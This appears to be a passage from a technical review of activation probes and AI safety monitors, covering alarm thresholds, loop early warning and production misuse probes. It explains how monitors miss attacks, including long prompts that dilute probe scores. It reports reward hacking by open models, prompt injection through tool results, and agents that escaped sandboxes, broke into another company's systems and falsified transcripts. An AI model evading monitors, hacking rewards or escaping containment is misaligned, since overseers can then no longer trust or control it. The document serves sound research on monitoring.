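The strongest evidence for supervised probes comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as a request for urgent medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples in four languages and four tones, with different lengths, topics and types of user. To discourage the probes from relying on telltale words such as "minor" and "trivial", the researchers removed examples dominated by such words.

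The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on six datasets from other sources, including doctors' reports, social-media posts and conversations with software tools, compared with more than 0.99 on new synthetic examples. Model size made only a modest difference, with AUROCs of 0.887 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.913 for Gemma 3 27B.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, however, the best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55 percent. The probes did worst relative to other monitors on posts about mental health, and the researchers could not fully explain why. A harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit also triggered the alarm until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

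Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the probes. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 such examples, so a developer can first train a probe on varied synthetic data and correct it after deployment.

These results look much better than ProbeDrift's results on new tasks, but the probes faced an easier kind of shift. The wording, source and format changed while the definition of high stakes stayed the same, and GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data. High stakes are also a property of the text, whereas a competence failure depends on what the model can do.

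### When variety can replace a one-class detector

Varied training data is most likely to work when the target stays the same and only its setting changes. For example, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning. The probes trained on varied non-mathematical tasks all had an AUROC above 0.90 on mathematics puzzles. Sparse-autoencoder probes did better with this training than with training on mathematics puzzles. GPT-5.2, which read the written reasoning, did worse than chance at the same task. However, no method did best on all nine of their tasks.

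ProbeDrift supports the same conclusion. With the amount of data fixed, a probe trained on several datasets from a different task scored 0.35 on short answers, better than the 0.26 for a probe trained on a single dataset from the same task. Variety in the training data helped more than similarity to the test task, although neither probe performed as well as output confidence.

Feng and colleagues tested whether variety in the training data also helps guards detect new kinds of failure. They trained guards on the original data plus six of the seven failure types and tested them on the type left out. For Gemma 2 9B, recall rose from 37.1 to 81.6 percent on scheming and from 2.8 to 40.7 percent on hidden tool calls, but reached only 1.9 percent on insecure code.

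Averaged over the seven failure types, these guards caught 51.8 percent of failures, compared with 39.2 percent for the original guard with both unfamiliarity detectors. Training on more varied failures gave better results in all six models. Some of the advantage arises because two of the failure types involve function calls, and training on one helps the guard catch the other.

To separate the effect of variety from that of overlap, Feng and colleagues also trained six guards, each on the original data plus one other failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. This "union" did about as well as the single broadly trained guard on most failures, so they conclude that variety alone is unreliable. But the comparison favours the union, because each of its guards may flag 1 percent of familiar safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6 percent.

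A developer who can list how a known failure might vary should therefore gather varied labelled examples first. A one-class detector is worth adding when the possible failures are too diverse to list and someone can review the harmless but unusual cases it flags. Neither approach solved the problem of detecting insecure code, which suggests that some failures will need their own examples.

### Reporting a held-out shift

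A probe said to work "out of distribution" may handle a new writing style or a failure unlike any in its training. Stacey and colleagues found that no two of the studies they surveyed used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets, and that 54 percent tested only one type of shift. Reports should state whether the test held out a source, language, task, kind of failure or input length. Input length matters for systems such as Gemini, which accept long contexts.

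They should also give some measure of how far the test data lie from the training data. McKenzie and colleagues compared word frequencies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p_test · log(p_test / p_train)

summed over the 5,000 most frequent tokens. A token that makes up 2 percent of the test text but 0.1 percent of the training text adds 0.02 × log 20, or 0.06. The divergence was 0.02 for new synthetic examples and 0.82 to 2.50 for the six outside datasets.

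Vocabulary divergence measures the shift from the training data but doesn't predict how much worse the monitor will perform. The monitor's AUROC was 0.90 on the closest dataset, a collection of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and 0.95 on a more distant set of ordinary and harmful conversations, with a divergence of 1.77. Differences in meaning or in the definition of a failure may matter more than vocabulary, so the report needs to describe those plainly too.

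Results for each held-out set should be reported separately, with the number of failures and normal cases in it, because some sets may contain only one kind. *Latent Undertow* (2026) holds out each of 29 datasets in turn, but only seven contain both malicious and benign prompts, so AUROC can be calculated only for those seven. On each of the other 22, accuracy is either the share of malicious prompts flagged or the share of benign prompts not flagged. A probe that flagged every prompt would score perfectly on nine of these 22.

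## Alarm thresholds, false alarms and early warning

A monitor that ranks failures well still needs a threshold to raise an alarm. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Suppose 8 percent of normal responses score above every failing response and the other 92 percent score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that limits false alarms to 5 percent of normal responses is higher than every failing response's score, so the monitor detects no failures.

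Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a real result much like this. In each task, an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model read a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction. The agent attempted each task ten times. A probe on its average activations predicted whether it would carry out the instruction in a given attempt, with an AUROC of 0.922. But at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5 percent of tasks, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt.

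### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a threshold with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of failures, raises false alarms on 5 percent of normal responses, and checks 100,000 responses:

| | 3% of responses fail | 0.3% of responses fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failing responses | 3,000 | 300 |
| True alarms | 2,700 | 270 |
| False alarms | 4,850 | 4,985 |
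| Share of alarms that are true | 36% | 5% |

The monitor has the same AUROC in both columns, but someone who reviews the alarms of the more reliable model has to read about 18 normal responses for every failure.

A more reliable model therefore needs a monitor with a lower false-alarm rate. If the monitor could still catch 90 percent of failures, cutting its false-alarm rate from 5 to about 0.5 percent would bring the share of alarms that are true back to 36 percent. However, raising the threshold also makes the monitor miss more failures. If the scores of failing and normal responses follow bell curves of equal width, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.98 and returns to 36 percent true alarms only at a false-alarm rate of about 0.3 percent, where it catches 58 percent of failures.

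Real probes can miss even more cases. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, McKenzie and colleagues' probes missed more than half of the high-stakes cases, which is one reason to pass uncertain cases to a larger model.

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each check and ten independent checks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. With twenty checks it is 64 percent. An operator who wants to avoid interrupting tasks unnecessarily therefore has to limit the false alarm rate per task, not per check.

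### Setting the threshold, and setting it again

Operators usually choose a threshold by calibrating it to an error budget. They decide, for example, that at most 5 percent of normal responses may raise an alarm, score a set of normal responses that the probe was not trained on, and pick the lowest threshold that stays within the budget.

An operator who sets the threshold at the highest score among n independent normal cases needs at least 59 cases to be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent. If more than 5 percent of all normal cases score above that threshold, the chance that none of the n did is less than 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 59. One of Gao's tests had only 23 normal cases, too few to certify even a 10 percent rate, which takes 29.

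A threshold calibrated on one kind of traffic may not suit another. On the tasks with planted instructions, Gao set thresholds for a 10 percent false alarm rate, but the rates on the test cases were 18.7 and 20.0 percent. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that the curated prompts developers often use for calibration can differ substantially from what real chatbot users write. The harmless Swahili conversations described in an earlier section, which set off nearly every alarm, are an extreme case.

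An update to the model can also shift the scores, so that a larger share of normal responses crosses the old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) set a probe's threshold for 5 percent false alarms and kept it fixed through such updates. The probe's rankings held up, but its false-alarm rate drifted away from 5 percent. The rate moved less when the updated model had already gone through post-training than when it was a base model. Resetting the threshold on harmless inputs restored the intended rate only if those inputs came from the same population as the original validation data.

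Resetting a threshold without labels is less reliable. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested several detectors in domains left out of their training. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 12–32 percent to 50–72 percent. Another's threshold carried over in four of five domains. Resetting the first detector's threshold to flag the usual share of 200 unlabelled runs lowered its average false-alarm rate only to 22–31 percent. This method assumes that attacks are as common in the new domain as in the old one, which an operator without labels cannot check.

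### Judging, detecting and warning

An alarm's timing matters as much as its accuracy. A monitor that checks a finished response lets the operator withhold it or generate another. A monitor that detects a failure under way lets the operator stop the response before the failure gets worse. An early warning comes before the onset, the first token of the failure, while the operator can still steer the model or have it write a different continuation.

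The value of an early warning depends on the failure. When a model starts repeating itself, a delay of a hundred tokens before the alarm wastes only a little computation, but an alarm that comes after an agent has deleted the wrong files is nearly useless.

AUROC for whole responses does not distinguish these three tasks. Researchers often score a response by its highest token score, regardless of where that token appears. A probe that reacts only once the failure is obvious can therefore achieve as high an AUROC as one that reacts beforehand.

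### PREWARN and repetition loops

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) introduced PREWARN, an evaluation protocol that scores the three tasks separately. They tried it on repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its token limit, here 4,096 new tokens. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from the instruction-tuned models Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On the main test prompts, 3.2 percent of Apertus responses, 7.8 percent of Llama's and 8.6 percent of Mistral's ended in a loop.

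They used Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, to label the onsets. It classified whether each response that reached the limit had degenerated into a loop and, if so, quoted the place where the repeated pattern first appeared. They counted responses that stopped by themselves as healthy.

Four reviewers then checked the labels in the test sets, with one person reading each response. They confirmed 1,000 of the 1,017 loops that Claude had found. Most of the other 17 were legitimate lists or brute-force searches. The reviewers kept Claude's onset for 74 percent of the confirmed loops on Apertus, 92 percent on Llama and 87 percent on Mistral. Ten of the Apertus onsets were between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late. Late onsets make a monitor look better than it is, because an alarm raised after the loop has started can count as an early warning. The published results use the corrected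 labels.

The probes are linear and read one layer of the residual stream at every token. De Negri and colleagues trained them to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop began, so that they would learn its early signs. They set each threshold on separate validation prompts so that at most 5 percent of healthy responses raised an alarm anywhere. This limit is strict for a monitor that checks every token. To meet it, a monitor that flagged tokens at random could flag only about one in 10,000.

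### Equal AUROC, different timing

AUROC was almost useless for choosing a monitor. A rule that flags only the last token of a response that reaches the limit had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, because every loop runs to the limit, but its alarm typically came about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop had started.

On Apertus, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but its warning coverage, the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that it flags, was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. De Negri and colleagues also compared 27 ways of training a probe. The probes' warning coverage on the test prompts correlated only weakly with their AUROC on the validation prompts (a rank correlation of 0.33), but strongly with their warning coverage on the validation prompts (0.94).

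They showed this even more clearly by rearranging a probe's scores. When they shuffled the token scores within each response, the first alarm came before the onset of about 95 percent of the loops. When they kept only the highest score in each response, the alarm came before the onset of only 1 or 2 percent. Neither version could run on a live model, but both preserve each response's highest score, so any AUROC based on that score is the same as for the original probe.

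These are the results for the probes that read the unmodified model, at a budget of 5 percent:

| | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Loops that raise an alarm | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| First alarm before the onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| The same for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
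| Share of the last 256 tokens before the onset flagged | 19% | 9% | 3% |
| Share of earlier tokens flagged | 6% | 3% | 5% |

The researchers also trained versions of the probes with adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers below the probe. These versions need a second pass through the adapted layers because the model must stay unchanged. Across both types of probe, each at its best layer, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the onset on Apertus and Llama. The adapters more than doubled warning coverage on every model but also added many flags long before the onset. On Apertus, adapters at the same layer raised the share of loops with an early first alarm only from 66 to 70 percent.

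On Mistral, even the probes with adapters mostly raised their first alarm after the onset. This may be partly because Mistral's loops start sooner, which leaves less time to give a warning. Judging by the median delay of the last-token rule, the typical onset is near token 410 on Mistral, compared with about 820 on Apertus and 1,140 on Llama. Timing cannot be the full explanation, though, because the Apertus and Llama probes flagged tokens just before the onset about three times as often as earlier ones, while the Mistral probe flagged them no more often.

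None of six simple rules based on length, repeated text or output confidence warned much more often than random alarms. Repetition becomes visible, and the model's confidence rises, only after the model has completed one cycle. The activations of Apertus and Llama therefore seem to contain an early sign that these rules miss. However, the rules have no trained parameters, and a trained text classifier might do better, as one did in Kirin's experiment with logic puzzles.

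Response length is another possible shortcut. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after a healthy response would already have ended, so a probe can learn to treat length as a warning sign. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge this, but their baselines do not include a rule that raises an alarm once a response passes a fixed length. Such a rule, calibrated to the same 5 percent budget, would show how much of the early warning depends on length.

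### New prompts and smaller budgets

De Negri and colleagues kept two sources, competitive programming and medical reasoning, entirely out of training and calibration. On the familiar sources, the thresholds set for 5 percent gave false alarms on 4.5 to 5.6 percent of healthy test responses. On the new sources, the rate was below 1 percent for every probe. The monitors stayed well within budget, but the probes that read the unmodified model also warned later there. This table is for those probes:

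| First alarm before the onset, among loops that raised an alarm | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% budget | 75% | 72% | 38% |
| 5% budget | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| 1% budget | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| 5% budget, new sources | 46% | 20% | 12% |

A threshold recalibrated on the new sources could use more of the false-alarm budget and would probably warn earlier. Apertus also looped far less often on these prompts, in only 0.2 percent of responses. At the measured false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent, about two in five alarms would be real, compared with about one in 29 if the rate had stayed at 5.6 percent.

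Adapters did not always have this problem. On Apertus, the probe with adapters at its own best layer raised its first alarm before the onset in every loop on the new sources, compared with 72 percent on the familiar ones, though the new sources had only 24 loops. Averaging over both new sources can hide a large difference between them. Llama's probe with adapters at its own best layer raised its first alarm before the onset in 95 percent of the loops on programming problems, but in only 2 percent of those on medical questions.

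The 1 percent budget matters most for frontier systems. A model that rarely fails needs a strict threshold, and a strict threshold delays the alarm. At 1 percent, the median first alarm came after the onset on all three models, by 38 tokens on Apertus, 250 on Llama and 300 on Mistral. If a model becomes more reliable, its monitor can therefore stop giving early warning and detect failures only after they start, even if the model's activations are as informative as before.

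### Warnings that depend on the setting

An apparent early warning may also depend on conditions that the test shares with training. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe on the activations of a robot-control model while a black rectangle covered part of its camera image. The probe identified the steps shortly before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972. When the image shifted instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689, which suggests that much of the apparent warning depended on the familiar visual change. Training and testing also used the same starting positions. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, report three negative results on a similar problem in language models, where a probe may detect the current situation instead of the coming action.

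### A signal for one failure and not for another

The PREWARN results rank two models in the opposite order from Carmichael's measurements. After controlling for confidence, Carmichael found a strong signal of token errors in Mistral 7B (0.313) and almost none in Llama 3.1 8B (0.093). In PREWARN, Llama's activations gave an early warning of loops, while Mistral's gave little.

Carmichael's figures are for base models, while De Negri and colleagues used instruction-tuned ones. This difference probably matters little for Mistral, since Carmichael also measured the instruction-tuned version 0.3 and found a slightly stronger signal, 0.339. De Negri and colleagues do not state which version they used. Carmichael has no result for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, although instruction tuning hardly changed the signal in a smaller Llama model.

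The targets also differ. Carmichael's probes are meant to detect tokens in Wikipedia articles that a model predicts worse than its confidence suggests. The loop probes run on text the model itself is generating and are meant to detect a failure in which its confidence rises. There is no obvious reason why training that preserves one signal should preserve the other.

Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that being able to detect one kind of failure from a model's activations does not guarantee being able to detect another. A developer who can easily detect token errors this way still has to test whether the activations give any warning of loops at the false-alarm rate the monitor will have to meet.

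## What has been shown on frontier systems

At least three frontier developers now use monitors that read activations. Google runs probes on public versions of Gemini, Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, and OpenAI uses probes to monitor its internal use of models. The monitors they describe are designed to detect misuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, or misconduct, such as an agent exceeding its instructions. These deployments are good evidence that activation monitoring works at full scale, but they do not show that a monitor for competence failures would.

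### Why long prompts defeat simple probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained probes on middle-layer activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input, before the model answers. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary security work. For example, someone who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach worked may well be a student.

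The training data contained short prompts and conversations of several turns, but one test used prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made these prompts by padding coding questions and harmful requests with whole open-source repositories. They put the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

A probe scores every token, and the simplest way to combine those scores into one number for the prompt is to average them. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 4 and every harmless token scores −1. On its own, the request averages 4. With the request inside 900,000 tokens of code, the prompt averages −0.9994, while the code alone averages −1, and no threshold set on short prompts will detect that difference.

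An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which the probe learns which tokens deserve weight:

score = Σ a_j v_j, with a_j = e^(q·y_j) / Σ e^(q·y_i)

Here y_j is the activation of token j after a small neural network has transformed it, v_j is that token's score, and q is a learned vector. Suppose the probe gives each harmful token e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of a harmless one. If 100 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt are harmful, they have 94 percent of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 100 have 1.6 percent, so the attention probe also misses the request.

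Taking the maximum token score solves this problem because harmless tokens cannot dilute it. Kramár and colleagues' version, MultiMax, adds up the highest token score from each of several learned scoring vectors. But the maximum tends to rise with prompt length even when the prompt is harmless. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59 percent chance.

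The design they selected for further tests is a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. With equal weights, a window with one stray token that scores 6 and nine tokens that score −1 averages −0.3, far below a window inside the harmful request that averages 4. A plain maximum over tokens would have returned the stray token's 6.

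### Error rates on Gemini

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.4% |
| Highest window (selected) | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
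| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

In the results of Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe raised no alarms on ordinary long prompts and missed seven of every eight long attacks, although they describe it as raising too many alarms on long prompts. The risk of false alarms comes from taking the maximum score. A MultiMax probe with 20 scoring vectors missed no long attacks but flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts.

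Training the attention probe on long prompts also works, but the stored activations no longer fit in accelerator memory, and the extra data handling made training 22 times as expensive. The highest-window probe performs nearly as well without being trained on long prompts.

The weighted error in the last column of the table counts false alarms on ordinary traffic far more heavily than missed attacks, because attacks are rare and nearly all users are harmless. That is a sensible choice for a company, but a detector with a weighted error of 2.6 percent can still miss a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns. The stated weights are 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on harmless security questions. However, the published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the stated weight of 5, the error would be about 3.1 percent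 for Flash and 4.2 percent for the selected probe.

In Kramár and colleagues' main results, both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have a lower weighted error than every probe, although the paper says in places that its best probes outperform the language models. The probes do beat the smaller Flash-Lite, which missed 55 percent of the long attacks. It is fair to describe the probes as comparable to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

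The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation prompts. For a typical design, this lowered the test error by only 0.3 percentage points compared with the median version. The choice of design mattered much more, as the median error was 6.4 percent for the averaging probe and 2.5 percent for the best design.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a language model

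A cascade combines a cheap detector with an expensive one. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Below the lower one, the system treats the prompt as harmless, and above the upper one as an attack. A language model reads only the prompts in between. If it reads a fraction f of them, the average cost per prompt is

cost = cost of probe + f × cost of language model

The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the total cost depends mainly on f, the fraction of prompts sent on. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. In the cost comparison, a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro for the doubtful cases was worse at every cost.

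A cascade can outperform the stronger of its two detectors because they make different mistakes. The probe clears some harmless prompts that the language model would have flagged. Reducing false alarms matters to developers because even the selected probe's false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent on short ordinary prompts means 7,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

These findings informed the probes that Google has put into production on Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, though some of the harmless prompts in them are real user traffic with personal details removed. The error rates cover only one domain and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer near the frontier. None of the results in this section guarantees that a monitor would withstand deliberate evasion.

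### Anthropic's cheap monitors

Anthropic ran similar tests in 2025. Its earlier safety filter used a separate language model to read every prompt, and using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25 percent to computing costs. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues examined how much of that added cost they could save by reusing what the guarded model had already computed. Using models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, they trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons.

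One of their probes scores each token and keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half:

m_j = 0.5 s_j + 0.5 m_(j−1)

The prompt's score is the highest value that m reaches. If harmless tokens score 0.1, a single token at 0.9 raises m to 0.5, while five in a row raise it to 0.875. This probe performed about as well as a separate language model that used between 2 and 9 percent of the guarded model's compute. A probe that averaged the whole prompt did worse than a separate model that used 0.6 percent of that compute. Retraining only the last layer of the guarded model worked better than either probe, and slightly outperformed a separate model that used 25 percent of the guarded model's compute.

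The evaluation covered only false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent, the range that matters in production. As the first stage of a cascade, the running-average probe and the retrained layer each cut the compute required more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The exact saving is uncertain because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential and the figure used for a probe's compute, 0.1 percent of the guarded model's, is only illustrative.

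The detectors that retrained a few layers of the large model matched fully trained classifiers on test data but had a clearly worse loss on validation data. Cunningham and colleagues think that reading a larger model's activations helps a detector generalise to unfamiliar prompts, and that this advantage does not show up on data resembling the training set. If they are right, a developer who compares detectors only on familiar data will underrate those built on the largest model.

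The running-average probe did poorly when Kramár and colleagues tried it on Gemini. It missed only 1.7 percent of the long attacks, but falsely flagged 13.6 percent of ordinary long prompts and 75 percent of harmless conversations about security. They set every probe's threshold on short prompts, and a higher threshold would have reduced this probe's false alarms. Still, a method that worked well at one frontier company needed a new design at another, mainly because the prompts were longer.

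OpenAI appears to use a longer cascade. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

Asking the model directly is also an alternative to using a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses and has the model assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The 78 percent measures agreement with that classifier, not the share of all misuse caught. The method adds little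 compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as Claude does. The larger Llama's stated confidence in the trivia experiments is consistent with this. A probe won't necessarily improve with the model, because it depends on what is linearly readable in each new one.

### Turning activations into text

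A probe measures only what its labels define. Anthropic has also developed a method that describes activations in ordinary language, without labels. The method, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), trains two extra copies of the model being studied. The first learns to turn an activation into text, and the second learns to turn that text back into an activation. Both copies get a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The second copy receives only the text, so the text has to contain much of the information in the activation.

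The descriptions became more informative as training went on, although nothing in this training requires them to be true or even readable. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 is completing a couplet and the description includes "rabbit", the rhyme it is about to use. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test 16 percent of the time, although the model never wrote that it did. In conversations with real users, the figure was below 1 percent.

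In another experiment, automated auditors investigated a small Claude model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without seeing the training data that caused the motive, the auditors found it in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the autoencoders and in less than 3 percent with other tools.

The descriptions are sometimes false. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not occur in the text. Such errors are easy to catch when they concern the text, but much harder when they concern the model's reasoning, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and checks them with other methods. The autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. At 300 tokens each, describing every activation in one layer of a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens.

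In May, Anthropic considered translating activations into text too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. By December, tools that do this were the basis of monitors the company runs in production, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The update adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This assessment comes from a team with strong reasons to want the tools to succeed, since it has shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to work that can help within 6 to 18 months.

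### Reward hacking in open models

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50 to 96 percent of attempts by three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents. The paper uses a broad definition that includes copying a remembered solution and reasoning about hidden tests, which helps explain the high rates.

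To find a signal of such behaviour, the company's researchers took the average activation on simple synthetic examples of code with cheating and subtracted the average on examples without it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues derived their trivia probes the same way. The company's researchers then searched web text for passages whose activations extend far in the resulting direction. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well only in speed tests, and another was about a program that hid information in an image so that it could cheat later. Neither is about the kind of code in the synthetic examples, so the direction is less likely to reflect only a quirk of those examples.

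Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the written reasoning. The probes also take little enough compute to run during training, when there is far too much text to review (one recent investigation at Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts). However, scores on these benchmarks are hard to interpret because reward hacking is so common there that even a probe that flags almost everything would have high precision. The same probe could produce mostly false alarms on a model that rarely cheats.

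The company also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells interpretability tools and, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, has held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership. The three models have open weights, so other researchers can test the claims by building the same kind of probe on them.

### What came from smaller models

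Most components of the Gemini monitor predate it. Linear probes date from 2016, and cascades come from a 2001 system for finding objects in images. McKenzie and colleagues had already taken the maximum over windows of tokens in their high-stakes probes for open models. Kramár and colleagues took these designs from earlier work, as well as the practice of testing on kinds of data left out of training.

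Nearly everything else had to be produced again for Gemini. Security experts labelled new prompts, the probes were trained on Gemini's own activations, and the thresholds were set from Gemini's scores on separate prompts. In the terms used earlier, the procedure transferred without the operating point. No probe was carried over from a small model to a large one.

Comparisons between probe designs transferred only partly. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes do very well on open academic datasets, where training and test data come from the same source, but that the same design missed 88 percent of the long attacks on Gemini. Model size probably has little to do with this reversal. Attention probes fail because of arithmetic that is the same in a model of any size, so the problem could have been found on a small model with long enough prompts, which the academic tests did not contain.

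This is encouraging for work on small models because it means that some failures at the frontier come from the data and can be reproduced with little compute. It is hard to guess which features of frontier traffic to imitate, though prompt length is an obvious one in hindsight.

### Why errors are harder to monitor than misuse

Whether a prompt is an attack doesn't depend on which model receives it, so Google can reuse its labelled prompts to train a probe for each successor. Labels for competence failures go partly out of date with every release, because each new model fails on somewhat different prompts.

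The text of an attack contains most of the evidence that it is one, even if the guarded model doesn't understand the request, so a separate language model a fraction of the size can detect attacks reasonably well. A model's errors often leave no such evidence in the text, and Cheang and colleagues found that they sometimes leave little in the activations.

The language model in a misuse cascade only has to classify requests as harmful or harmless, but in an error cascade it would have to check whether answers are right. When the monitored model is the strongest one available, no stronger model can do this. The operator can still run code against tests, check a proof by computer or compare several sampled answers, but each of these methods works only for certain tasks.

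Misuse probes are also never compared with output confidence, the baseline against which error probes did worst, because token probabilities reveal little about whether a user means harm. Carmichael's tests showed that output confidence is the first baseline to compare against for competence failures. However, Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with capable language models reading the same text, a harder test than most studies of error probes include.

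Reward hacking is the monitored behavior most closely related to competence failure, because a model may cheat when it cannot solve a task honestly. Goodfire proposes using this connection to find impossible tasks in training with its probes. The probes could reveal some competence failures indirectly, but there is no reason to expect them to flag honest mistakes, which involve no cheating.

Anthropic's plans also focus on misconduct rather than errors. Lindsey says the team is currently focused on monitoring misalignment that the model does not verbalize and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. This is understandable, since misconduct by a capable agent can do more damage than a factual error. As a result, error monitors receive much less investment, and the evidence for them so far comes mostly from open models.

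### Who can read the activations

Reading a model's activations requires access to its weights. The developers of Gemini, Claude and GPT do not release those weights, so outside researchers cannot train probes on these models or check published ones. Public tests therefore rely on open-weight models. Anthropic released trained autoencoders for several open models, and Kramár and colleagues repeated part of their work on open models and data. Published work on the closed models also omits some details for commercial reasons, such as the costs in Anthropic's cascade.

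Outside investigators may have little access to the model they are investigating, as an incident in July 2026 shows. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not access the model either. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

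The words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91 pages, according to Henry. In principle, an investigator who has the exact tokens from a complete transcript and a way to run the model can recompute the activations later, because they depend only on the weights and the tokens (apart from small rounding differences). Here, the investigators had no way to run the model. Developers could help by keeping the weights of any model involved in an incident and running outsiders' probes on it, without handing over the weights.

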